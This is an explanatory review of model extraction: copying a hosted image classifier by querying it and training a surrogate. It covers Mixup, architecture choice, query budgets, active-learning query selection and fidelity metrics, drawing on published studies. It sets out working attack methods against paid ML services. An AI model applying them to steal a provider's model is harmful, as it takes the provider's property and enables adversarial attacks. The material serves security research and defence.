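# Copying a hosted classifier by querying it, and what Mixup data augmentation changes

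## How a user copies a classifier, and how the copy is measured

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model using only the outputs it returns. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs, sentences or medical scans into a fixed list of classes. A company trains the classifier, keeps it on its own servers and lets customers use it through an interface, often for a fee. Customers never see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its training data. Research papers call the hosted model the victim, the target or the teacher, and the copy the substitute, the thief or the student. Plainer names for the two are the provider's model and the surrogate.

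A query is an input that a user sends, and the query budget is the number of inputs the user may send. Price, a cap in the interface, or the user's wish to stay unnoticed can set that budget. Services differ in what they return for each query. A hard label gives only the top class ("cat"), while a soft label gives a probability for every class (cat 0.80, fox 0.15, dog 0.05). *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists some levels in between, such as the top class with its score, and one level more detailed than soft labels, which is logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. More detailed outputs generally allow a better copy.

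### The query-and-train loop

The user starts with unlabelled inputs, such as photographs from the web, sends each one to the provider's model and records the output. They then train the surrogate on these input-output pairs, much as they would train on labels from human annotators. Some users stop after one pass, while others choose or create new inputs based on what the surrogate has learned and repeat the process.

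Training adjusts the surrogate's weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, and the standard loss for this job is cross-entropy. Write $f_k(x)$ for the probability that the provider's model gives to class $k$ on input $x$, and $g_k(x)$ for the surrogate's. Over $n$ queries and $K$ classes the loss is

$$L(g) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_i)\,\log g_k(x_i).$$

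Suppose that, for an image with two possible classes, the provider's model returns (0.9, 0.1) and the untrained surrogate returns (0.6, 0.4). The loss is about 0.55. It reaches its minimum, about 0.33, when the surrogate matches the provider's confidence by returning exactly (0.9, 0.1), and rises again if the surrogate becomes more confident. With a hard label, the target is (1, 0), so only one term remains in the inner sum. The loss then keeps falling as the surrogate approaches complete certainty, so training on hard labels pushes it towards certainty on every image.

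The formula does not specify which inputs to send, what kind of network to train or what weights to start from, and most of the research is about those choices.

### Where the method came from

Training one model on another's outputs began as a way for owners to shrink their own models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and named the technique knowledge distillation. They first tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft labels, its errors fell to 74. They attribute this to the information in the small probabilities. A model shown a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still a far larger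 one than it gives "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects how the model generalises.

Another of their tests ought to worry a provider. They removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected a single parameter, the small network's overall tendency to choose "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They tuned that correction on the test set, which somewhat inflates the figure, but the soft labels on the other digits had still carried most of the information the network needed to recognise 3s.

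Distillation normally happens with the owner's consent. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) note in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that it commonly assumes full access to the teacher's internals and original training data. A customer of a hosted service does not have access to either.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little that can matter. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and at BigML, a smaller machine-learning service, and then copied them through the public interface. For a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, they did not even need to train a surrogate. Such a model computes

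$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta.$$

Each soft label therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and $\beta$. With $d$ input features there are $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ random queries are almost always enough to solve for them. The attack on Amazon's digit classifier took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying decision trees at BigML required a different method, which searches for the paths through the tree and took up to 4,013 queries. All of these copies matched the original on every input the researchers tested. The largest of these attacks would have cost about two dollars at Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per thousand queries.

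A service can make copying harder by returning only hard labels. Tramèr and colleagues still made copies of several kinds of model that matched the original on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Deep networks are much harder to copy by algebra. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the exact weights of networks with one hidden layer, given raw scores at very high numerical precision. They also proved that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed for an exact copy grows exponentially with the network's width. To copy deeper networks, the user generally has to return to querying the classifier and training a model on its answers.

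In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues ran that loop using only hard labels from a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. In one version, they started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They had the MetaMind model label these and trained a surrogate on the results. They then doubled the collection by adding a copy of each image, nudged in the direction in which the surrogate's output was most sensitive. They had the new images labeled, retrained the surrogate, and repeated the process until they had about 6,400 images.

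The surrogate was a poor copy. It classified 67.00% of test digits correctly, against 94.97% for the MetaMind model on MetaMind's own validation data. A second surrogate, which started from 150 real MNIST images, reached 81.20%. But Papernot and colleagues wanted the surrogate for making adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a classifier to err. When they sent these to MetaMind, the hosted model misclassified 78.72% of those made with the trackpad surrogate and 84.24% of those made with the second one. Each pixel could change by as much as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the researchers judged the digits still readable. They also attacked models they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services, using simpler surrogates and 800 queries each, and the misclassification rates were 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively.

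People copy classifiers for two reasons, which Jagielski and colleagues call theft and reconnaissance. In theft, the user wants a cheap substitute for the service, either to stop paying per query or to sell the same service to others, so the copy only has to do the job well. In reconnaissance, the user wants a local model they can examine to learn about the provider's model, which they can't inspect directly. They might look for inputs that will fool the provider's model, or test whether a particular person's record was in its training data. A weak classifier can be enough for reconnaissance, as the trackpad surrogate was.

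### Accuracy, fidelity and adversarial fidelity

The different aims need different yardsticks. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate and the provider's model give the same class, right or wrong. With $y_i$ for the true class of test input $x_i$, and $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ for the top classes that the provider's model and the surrogate choose,

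$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat g(x_i)=y_i], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat g(x_i)=\hat f(x_i)].$$

A surrogate's fidelity can be very different from its accuracy. Suppose a provider's model sorts 100 test scans into healthy and diseased and gets only 60 right. A surrogate repeats 57 of the 60 correct answers and 38 of the 40 mistakes, so its fidelity is 95%. On the five scans where the models differ, the surrogate is wrong three times and right twice, so its accuracy is only 59%. A second surrogate that gets 90 scans right must disagree with the provider's model on at least 30 of them, so its fidelity cannot exceed 70%. A thief would want the second surrogate, but the first would be more useful for studying the provider's model.

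The conflict is smaller when the provider's model is accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to copy. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out that fidelity also has a practical advantage, since measuring it requires no true labels. The user can hold back some answered queries from training and check whether the surrogate gives the same answers.

Adversarial fidelity is the same agreement measured on adversarial examples. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) introduced it alongside the two older measures. Many papers report a related measure, transferability, which is the share of adversarial examples made against the surrogate that also fool the provider's model. Papernot and colleagues measured this. An example counts as transferring if both models misclassify it, even if their wrong answers differ. Transferability also doesn't closely track the surrogate's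 accuracy. In a test on German traffic signs, the least accurate of three surrogates, at 60.12%, produced examples that transferred as well as or better than those from the other two.

A surrogate can't be expected to reach perfect fidelity, because training is partly random. Jagielski and colleagues measured this effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They ran the same extraction ten times on one fixed set of the provider's answers, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The resulting models agreed with one another on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of images made of random noise. Fixing both the starting weights and the data order raised agreement on ordinary images only to 93.7%, because graphics processors add some randomness of their own. These limits are specific to Fashion-MNIST, where the models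 are about 90% accurate, and agreement would presumably be higher on an easier task. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that much of the disagreement between surrogates and the provider's model falls on the provider's errors, which surrogates learn less well than its correct answers.

Copies with similar fidelity can still classify particular inputs differently. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, extracted a classifier of chest X-rays, then made 5,000 variants of the surrogate at each of ten settings by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. Fidelity to the provider's model stayed close to 0.96 throughout. No variant differed from the original surrogate on more than about 4% of images, but the variants differed on different images. With 1% of units switched off, 30% of the X-rays had at least one variant that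 disagreed with the surrogate, and with 10% switched off, 72% did. An image counts even if only one of the 5,000 variants disagrees, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much any two copies would differ, but they show that a patient's result may depend on which of several equally faithful copies a user has.

### Mixup and the three places it can enter

Mixup is a form of data augmentation, the practice of making extra training examples out of the ones already to hand. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced it as a general aid to training. It takes two examples at random and blends both the inputs and the labels in the same proportion:

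$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha).$$

For images, the blend is a pixel-by-pixel weighted average and looks like a double exposure. Mixup draws the mixing proportion $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution with density proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha = 1$, every proportion between 0 and 1 is equally likely. When $\alpha$ is below 1, most draws land near 0 or 1, so each blend is nearly one of its two originals, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, Mixup approaches ordinary training. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the draws cluster around one half, which makes the blends more even.

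Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and cut the test error of one standard network from 5.6% to 4.2%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger pictures. There, values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4 worked, and large values made the network underfit.

In ordinary training the labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the true classes. In extraction they are the provider's answers. Say the provider's model has returned (0.9, 0.1) for one image and (0.2, 0.8) for another, and the user blends them with $\lambda = 0.7$. The blended label is

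$$0.7\,(0.9,\ 0.1) + 0.3\,(0.2,\ 0.8) = (0.69,\ 0.31).$$

The blended label is a guess about the provider's model, because nobody has sent the model the blended image. It assumes that the model's output changes linearly from one original image to the other. The model might actually return (0.69, 0.31), (0.95, 0.05) or (0.40, 0.60). With more than two classes, it might choose a class that belongs to neither original. Zhang and colleagues counted such misses on blends of CIFAR-10 images, and networks with ordinary training missed more often than networks trained with Mixup.

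The user has to rely on the guess only if they blend images after querying. If they blend images before sending them, they get the provider's real answer for each blend, but each blend uses a query. A limit of 1,000 queries then covers 1,000 originals, or 500 originals and 500 blends, so blending helps only if the blends improve the copy more than the photographs they replace would have.

A user who blends while training the surrogate combines inputs whose answers they have already paid for. A thousand answered images make 499,500 pairs, and the user can blend each pair in any proportion without sending more queries, but the blended labels are all guesses. MixMatch, a training method that Jagielski and colleagues used for extraction, includes this kind of blending.

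The provider may also have used Mixup to train its own model. The user does not control this and may not know about it, but it changes the answers they receive. Mixup pushes a model to behave more linearly between its training examples, so blended labels should be better guesses of the model's answers to blended inputs. Experiments are needed to show whether the whole model becomes easier to copy.

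### Why results from different papers rarely line up

Oliynyk and colleagues found that methods mostly cannot be ranked by comparing the fidelity figures reported in different papers. They gathered 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour and studied the 47 that deal with image classifiers. They sorted these by what the user knows at the start. The surrogate may or may not share the provider's architecture, and the provider's model may return hard labels, probabilities or explanations of its predictions.

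The user's images may be from the same source as the provider's training data, of the same kind but from another source (problem-domain data), unrelated, or entirely synthetic. That makes 24 combinations. No combination has more than 11 papers, and a quarter have none.

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that surrogates should only be compared within one combination, which seems right. A surrogate that reaches 90% fidelity on images from the provider's own collection can't be ranked above one that reaches 80% on random holiday photographs. Researchers also disagree on which combination their work belongs to. If a researcher splits a dataset in half, trains the provider's model on one half and queries it with the other, some count the queries as original data and others as problem-domain data.

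Results are hard to compare even within a single combination. None of the three usual measures, accuracy, fidelity and transferability, appears in all 47 papers. Accuracy is the most common, but it means little unless the paper also gives the accuracy of the provider's model. Transferability depends heavily on how strongly the researcher alters the images, and the maximum alteration ranged from 0.01 in one paper to 0.90 in another. In 29 papers, the authors did not state whether the surrogate started from random weights or from weights pretrained on a large general dataset, which can give it a considerable head start.

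The reported number of queries can also be misleading. Researchers often report the maximum they allowed, although the surrogate may have stopped improving long before they reached it. The evidence is also weighted towards easy datasets, since 45 of the 47 papers used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, which all consist of very small images.

Oliynyk and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state what data, architecture, pretrained weights and type of answer they assume, and count any queries used to check the surrogate towards the query budget. Researchers should report both accuracy and fidelity on an unmodified standard test set, and relate the number of queries to the difficulty of the task, for instance to the size of the provider's training set. They should also test each ingredient of a method by removing it. For Mixup, that would mean running the same extraction with and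 without blending, at the same query budget. Oliynyk and colleagues also ask for negative results, public code, and trials against defences and real services.

The research looks furthest from practice in its query budgets. Most experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and methods that work without real images often used more than a million. Oliynyk and colleagues compare these budgets with a survey of deployed models, most of which accepted no outside queries. Unlimited access was the next most common policy, but some models allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, or fewer than 100.

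## Architecture and number of samples: 180 surrogate configurations against three image classifiers

### What earlier experiments suggested

A user copying a classifier usually doesn't know the provider's architecture, and has to choose one for the surrogate and decide how many queries to send. For several years, a main reference on both choices was *Knockoff Nets* (2019), by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz. They trained four classifiers to stand in for the provider's model, covering everyday objects, 200 bird species, indoor scenes and stages of diabetic eye disease. All four were ResNet-34s, 34-layer networks from a widely used family of image models. The user in these tests had no images chosen for the task and queried with general photographs, many of them from ImageNet. The provider's model returned soft labels.

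After 60,000 queries with randomly chosen ImageNet images, the bird surrogate classified 68.0% of test birds correctly, compared with 76.5% for the model it copied, even though only about 1% of the bird species were among ImageNet's classes.

Orekondy and colleagues held the provider's model fixed and tried seven surrogate architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to the much deeper ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161. Accuracy rose roughly with the surrogate's complexity. The family of network mattered less, since ResNet-34 and the older, plainer VGG-16 copied each other about equally well. They advised users to pick a more complex surrogate, although size made little difference in their test on a live commercial service.

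Most later work agreed that a surrogate should be at least as complex as the provider's model. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists more than ten papers on the question, a few of which found that more complex surrogates did worse. Researchers have often ignored the majority advice. When Oliynyk and colleagues counted which networks researchers had used to copy which, the most common pairing of named architectures was a ResNet-18 surrogate for the larger ResNet-34.

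*Knockoff Nets* also tested whether a user can save queries by choosing images well. A program scored each category of image and drew more often from categories that had been useful, for instance because the provider's model had answered confidently. When the pool of 2.2 million images included the provider's own training images, the bird surrogate needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random choice reached with 60,000. Without those images, the gains were mostly small. The method gave no gain on the eye-disease classifier even with the training images in the pool (48.3% accuracy, against 48.9% for random choice), because that classifier was confident about every image, so the program could not tell which categories were more useful.

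Finally, Orekondy and colleagues reduced the provider's answers to hard labels for the everyday-objects classifier. The surrogates kept 76% to 84% of the accuracy they reached with full probabilities. The larger 2025 study used hard labels throughout.

### The 180 configurations

*Attackers Can Do Better* trained three classifiers on CIFAR-10 to stand in for the provider's model. SimpleNet, with about 5 million weights, reached 91.76% accuracy on the test images. The other two were ResNet-34s with about 21 million weights each. The one that started from random weights reached 93.61%, and the one pretrained on ImageNet reached 97.14%.

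The surrogates were SimpleNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The user's images came from CIFAR-10, from CINIC-10 (a collection of real photographs in the same ten classes), or from an image generator. The user sent 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 45,000 images, chosen at random or by one of three selection methods. Three architectures, three sources, five budgets and four ways of choosing make 180 configurations, and the researchers tried all 180 against each of the three classifiers. They scored every copy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so each image counts for 0.01 percentage points.

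Two features of this design favour the user. The CIFAR-10 queries are images from the provider's own training collection, which few real customers would have. The researchers also held back 5,000 images from each source for tuning the surrogate's training. A user can measure fidelity on those images only by querying them too, but the budgets don't count those queries. If one counts them, as Oliynyk and colleagues later recommended, the 1,000-query copies may have used as many as 6,000.

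### How fidelity grows with the number of queries

The table gives fidelity, in per cent, for surrogates trained on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. Both ResNet surrogates started from ImageNet weights, and SimpleNet started from random weights.

| Queries | SimpleNet copying SimpleNet | ResNet-18 copying random-start ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 copying random-start ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 copying pretrained ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 copying pretrained ResNet-34 |
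|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.39 | 82.50 | 78.74 | 82.68 | 81.79 |
| 5,000 | 73.01 | 88.54 | 87.24 | 88.94 | 90.91 |
| 10,000 | 79.93 | 91.01 | 90.51 | 92.31 | 92.73 |
| 20,000 | 86.33 | 92.40 | 92.39 | 94.13 | 95.16 |
| 45,000 | 90.61 | 93.40 | 93.50 | 95.44 | 96.84 |

Early queries raise fidelity far more than late ones. When SimpleNet copies SimpleNet, going from 1,000 to 5,000 queries adds 5.7 percentage points of fidelity per thousand queries, while going from 20,000 to 45,000 adds 0.17. When a pretrained ResNet-34 copies a ResNet-34, the gains are 2.3 and 0.07. The ResNet-34 surrogate reaches most of its fidelity with very few queries, and at 5,000 it already agrees with the provider's model slightly more often than the SimpleNet surrogate does at 45,000.

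The late queries look less wasteful when measured by the share of remaining disagreements they remove. Between 20,000 and 45,000 queries, disagreements fall by about a third for both copies, from 13.67% of test images to 9.39% for SimpleNet and from 4.84% to 3.16% for the pretrained ResNet-34. Whether this improvement is worth the extra queries depends on what the copy is for. Price is unlikely to be the deciding factor, because Orekondy and colleagues reported that image-recognition services charged $1 to $2 per thousand queries, so the extra 25,000 would cost $25 to $50.

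### Matching the architecture to the data

At 1,000 queries, a ResNet-18 surrogate copied all three classifiers better than a ResNet-34 surrogate did. The largest gap, 3.76 points, was for the ResNet-34 classifier trained from random initialization, even though the ResNet-34 surrogate had the same architecture as that classifier. By 45,000 queries, the ResNet-34 surrogate copied all three better, but only by 0.10, 0.24 and 1.40 points.

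A likely reason is that a larger network can fit the same 1,000 answers in more ways, and many of those fits misclassify new images. More answers rule out more of these bad fits, and the extra capacity starts to help with finer distinctions. The Vienna researchers therefore recommend choosing the surrogate's architecture to suit the amount and difficulty of the user's data rather than the size of the provider's model. The provider's network may be much larger than its task needs, in which case a user gains nothing by matching it.

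In a rough test, the paper's own tables partly support the rule. The paper considers CINIC-10 harder than CIFAR-10 and the generated images easier, so ResNet-34 should beat ResNet-18 most often on CINIC-10 and least often on the generated images. With random selection, there are 15 comparisons for each source of images (five budgets against three classifiers). ResNet-34 has the higher fidelity in 11 of 15 on CINIC-10 and in 7 of 15 on each of the other two sources.

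The same comparisons suggest that the provider's model still affects which surrogate wins. ResNet-34 wins 11 of 15 comparisons when copying the pretrained ResNet-34, and 7 of 15 when copying each of the other two classifiers. The rule is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is thin. Many of these wins are tiny, and the tables give one figure per configuration, with no spread over repeated runs. At 20,000 CIFAR-10 queries against the random-start ResNet-34, for example, the winner is ahead by a single test image.

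The two surrogates in that near-tie are another example of equally faithful copies that differ. ResNet-18 classifies 93.35% of the test images correctly and ResNet-34 94.73%, a difference of 138 images. Baltz and colleagues found such differences with chest X-rays and also with census records, where the surrogate and the provider's model had the same design.

All this evidence also comes from a narrow range of networks. None of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used EfficientNet or vision transformers, newer designs that performed best on CIFAR-10 at the time of the review.

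### Architecture or pretraining?

SimpleNet is the weakest surrogate at every budget, even when the target is also SimpleNet. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries against that target, it reaches 50.39% fidelity, while ResNet-18 reaches 81.31%. The ResNet surrogates started from ImageNet weights, so they could already pick out edges, textures and many kinds of object before the first query, whereas SimpleNet had to learn all of that from the provider's answers. The results therefore don't prove that bigger networks make better copies.

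The gap between the two shrinks from 31 points at 1,000 queries to 1.1 points at 45,000. Pretraining probably explains most of the early gap, because a gap caused by SimpleNet's small size should persist as queries increase. The Vienna researchers suspect that SimpleNet also lacks the capacity to learn CIFAR-10 any better, which could account for some of the remaining gap.

This is only a reasonable guess, because the study has no ResNet surrogate trained from random weights and no pretrained SimpleNet. Its only comparison of architectures on equal terms is between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, both pretrained. With randomly chosen CIFAR-10 queries, those two never differ by more than 3.76 points, so the choice between them matters little compared with the 31-point gap.

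The older results have a similar weakness. In the main tests of *Knockoff Nets*, every surrogate started from ImageNet weights, as did the provider's models. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which retested the method, also built its surrogates on public pretrained networks. According to a survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the retest showed that the method worked across different architectures as long as both models were pretrained.

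The Vienna researchers also advise users to train the surrogate the same way the provider trained its model. Their evidence is that SimpleNet, which started from random weights, copies the random-start ResNet-34 better than it copies the pretrained one. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images the difference is small (91.41% against 90.33%), but with generated images it is 68.34% against 51.01%. These figures show which models are easier to copy with a surrogate that wasn't pretrained. They give no reason to skip pretraining when the provider skipped it, because both pretrained surrogates copied the random-start ResNet-34 better than SimpleNet did, at every budget and with every source of images.

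### Original, similar and generated images

The source of the images mattered more than the choice between the two ResNets. With 45,000 random queries, ResNet-18 copied the pretrained ResNet-34 with 95.44% fidelity using CIFAR-10, 91.76% using CINIC-10 and 74.00% using generated images. Even 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave much higher fidelity (82.68%) than 45,000 generated ones.

The CINIC-10 result matters most in practice because photographs of the right kinds of object are easy to find, but it may be somewhat inflated. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet photographs, so unless the researchers removed the CIFAR-10 images, some of the "similar" queries came from the provider's own collection. Oliynyk and colleagues advise researchers to check for this kind of overlap.

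The researchers generated images with Stable Diffusion, which turns a written prompt into a picture. The prompt "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour, so they listed some thirty kinds of bird by name, from cassowary to nuthatch. "Airplane" always produced the same type of aircraft in flight, while "plane" gave more variety. A user with no photographs could also generate images this way, provided they know what the classes are.

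More generated images did not always increase fidelity. When ResNet-18 copied the pretrained ResNet-34, fidelity fell from 72.14% at 5,000 queries to 69.16% at 20,000, then rose to 74.00% at 45,000.

A user would probably not notice this, because they can only test the surrogate on images they have. The next table compares the fidelity the user would measure on held-out images from their own source with the fidelity on real CIFAR-10 test images. The surrogate is again a ResNet-18 copying the pretrained ResNet-34.

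| User's images | Queries | Fidelity on the user's held-back images | Fidelity on CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 72.18% | 73.41% |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 83.48% | 91.76% |
| Generated | 1,000 | 95.50% | 67.10% |
| Generated | 45,000 | 97.50% | 74.00% |

The check only covers inputs like the ones the user has. The user with CINIC-10 therefore has a better copy than they think. The user with generated images sees 95.50% agreement after 1,000 queries and might well stop there, even though the surrogate gives a different answer from the hosted classifier on a third of real photographs.

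The Vienna researchers conclude from this that images harder than the provider's training data make better queries than easier ones. They count a collection as harder if surrogates score lower on its held-out images than on the CIFAR-10 test set. The conclusion is shaky because it rests on only one harder collection and one easier one. CINIC-10 also consists of real photographs and the other collection doesn't, which alone might explain the result.

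### Choosing queries with active learning

Active learning reduces the number of labels (here, the provider's answers) needed to train a model by using the partly trained model to help choose which examples to label next. *Attackers Can Do Better* uses a modified form of ActiveThief, which Pal and colleagues published in 2020.

The user first queries the classifier with a random batch of images, the seed, and trains the surrogate on the outputs. They then look for images close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a very small alteration would change the class it predicts. The surrogate is most likely to be wrong there, so querying these images should improve it more. Because the closest images may all resemble one another, the user collects twice as many as they need and keeps the half that is most spread out. They query these, retrain the surrogate from scratch on everything so far,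 and repeat. If the total budget is $q$ queries, the seed has $s$ images and there are $r$ rounds, each round uses $(q-s)/r$ queries.

The detailed results cover generated images, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. At 10,000 queries, active learning raised fidelity by 3.28 points when the provider's model was SimpleNet, 5.15 when it was the randomly initialized ResNet-34, and 4.98 when it was the pretrained ResNet-34. For both ResNet-34s, 10,000 chosen images gave a better copy than all 45,000. At 20,000 queries, the gains were between 1.23 and 4.46 points. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries, fidelity rose in three cases and fell in three. The researchers suggest that a surrogate trained on a very small seed is too poor a guide to which images are worth querying. At 45,000 queries, the user sends the whole pool, so there is no selection to make.

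They also tried adversarial augmentation, in which the user picks images at random and also queries a copy of each one, changed just enough to cross the surrogate's decision boundary. This was less reliable. At 10,000 queries, it lowered fidelity to SimpleNet by 3.79 points but raised fidelity to the random-start ResNet-34 by 2.84 points.

Choosing queries helped less on real photographs. When ResNet-18 copied the random-start ResNet-34, selection gained 1.73 points over random choice at 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and 0.92 at 10,000. With CINIC-10, the gains were 0.50 and 1.26. These images were already good queries, so selecting among them added less. *Knockoff Nets* found its large savings when most of a huge pool was irrelevant to the task and the program had to find the useful part.

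The generated-image attack was still remarkably query-efficient. With 10,000 chosen queries, its copy of the random-start ResNet-34 reached 78.51% accuracy. Earlier attacks that used no real images and received hard labels sent from over a million to 20 million queries. Most did no better, though the two best reached 84.51% and 87.93%. The comparison is loose because the attacks targeted provider models of differing accuracy. The query count also leaves out the vast number of real photographs used to train Stable Diffusion.

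### Does the provider's accuracy limit fidelity?

In the tests where surrogate and provider's model had the same architecture, fidelity came close to the accuracy of the provider's model and never passed it. The Vienna researchers conclude that the provider's accuracy limits fidelity. They explain this by splitting fidelity into two parts. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the provider's model, $r$ the share of its correct answers that the surrogate repeats, and $w$ the share of its wrong answers that the surrogate repeats, with the same wrong class. Then

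$$\text{fidelity} = a\,r + (1-a)\,w.$$

For SimpleNet copying SimpleNet with 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, $r$ is 94.83% and $w$ is 43.57%:

$$0.9176 \times 0.9483 + 0.0824 \times 0.4357 = 0.8702 + 0.0359 = 0.9061.$$

The provider's model classifies 9,176 of the 10,000 images correctly, and the surrogate gives the same answer on 8,702 of these. The provider's model misclassifies the other 824, and the surrogate makes the same mistake on 359 of them. The two models therefore disagree on 474 images that the provider's model gets right and 465 that it gets wrong, so about half of all disagreements fall on the 8% of images that the provider's model misclassifies.

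The random-start ResNet-34 is a more extreme case. Its ResNet-34 surrogate repeated 98.44% of the correct answers from the provider's model but only 21.13% of the mistakes. The surrogate was more accurate than that model (96.67% against 93.61%), but correcting many of its errors lowered the surrogate's fidelity.

One likely reason is that the queries came from the provider's own training collection. A network usually gets nearly all of its training images right, so its answers would have been close to the true labels, with few mistakes for the surrogate to learn. CINIC-10 provides a test of this explanation because most of its images were new to the provider's model. With 45,000 CINIC-10 queries, the same surrogate repeated 42% of the mistakes, twice as many. Part of that rise may be coincidence, because a weaker surrogate makes more errors of its own and some will match. For the pretrained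 ResNet-34, the share of repeated mistakes fell from 51% with CIFAR-10 to 42% with CINIC-10, so the use of training images as queries can't be the only factor.

The limit itself is a pattern in the results and not a logical bound. A perfect copy of a bad classifier has 100% fidelity, since it repeats every mistake. The formula shows when fidelity passes the provider's accuracy:

$$a\,r + (1-a)\,w > a \quad\text{exactly when}\quad (1-a)\,w > a\,(1-r).$$

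A surrogate's fidelity exceeds its target's accuracy when the mistakes it repeats outnumber the correct answers it misses. In the study's own tables, a ResNet-34 surrogate copying SimpleNet with 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries repeated 160 mistakes and missed 141 correct answers, so its fidelity was 91.95%, just above SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%. *Attackers Can Do Better* also lists an earlier attack, by Pape and colleagues, with 94.09% fidelity to a classifier that was 93.70% accurate.

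The formula also suggests why so many results end up near the supposed limit. A surrogate that always gave the true class would repeat all of the provider's correct answers and none of its mistakes, so $r = 1$, $w = 0$, and its fidelity would equal the provider's accuracy. A user whose collected answers are almost all true labels is training a surrogate towards this result.

The researchers conclude that a more accurate classifier is easier to copy faithfully, at least for a user with good data. This would follow if $r$ and $w$ stayed the same, because surrogates repeat correct answers far more often than mistakes. With SimpleNet's values of $r$ and $w$, copying a model with 97.14% accuracy would give a fidelity of 93.4%. But when SimpleNet copied the pretrained ResNet-34, which has that accuracy, its fidelity was only 90.33%, slightly lower than when it copied its own architecture. The higher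 accuracy didn't raise fidelity because SimpleNet repeated a smaller share of the correct answers, 91.7%.

With generated images, the order reversed. After 45,000 queries, ResNet-18 reached 78.78% fidelity to SimpleNet, 77.28% to the random-start ResNet-34 and 74.00% to the pretrained one, so the most accurate classifier was the hardest to copy. Even where the pattern holds, three classifiers are too few to establish its cause. The most accurate classifier is also the only one that started from ImageNet weights, as did the surrogates that copied it best.

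## What the user already has: pretrained models and similar data

The surrogates that copied the CIFAR-10 classifiers best started from ImageNet weights, and in the strongest tests the user also had images from the provider's own collection. The user got neither from the provider's answers, so a copy can be very good even if those answers contributed little. To find out what its interface gives away, a provider has to separate the contribution of its answers from that of the weights and images the user already had.

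### Classifiers built on public foundation models

A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of data so that others can adapt it to their own tasks. A company can download one, add a final layer for its own classes, and quickly have an accurate classifier. A user who wants to copy that classifier can download the same foundation model. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) tested how much this helps.

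Raj and Varma built the provider's model from seven public networks. Four were ResNets, pretrained on the 1.2 million photographs of the standard ImageNet collection. The other three were vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and relate each patch to all the others. These had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images. In the main test, they trained only the final layer of each network, a shortcut called linear probing, on CIFAR-10, Indoor-67 (67 kinds of indoor scene) and Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object).

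The surrogate was always ViT-L/16, the largest of the seven networks, again with only the final layer trained. The user sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs, received hard labels, and set aside 500 of the answers for tuning. Each cell below lists, in per cent, the accuracy of the provider's model, then the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity.

| Provider's network | CIFAR-10 | Indoor-67 | Caltech-256 |
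|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.74 / 82.97 / 73.20 | 54.70 / 36.87 / 40.22 | 67.75 / 47.42 / 46.23 |
| ResNet-34 | 81.96 / 88.92 / 77.85 | 58.06 / 39.70 / 39.63 | 74.36 / 54.86 / 52.39 |
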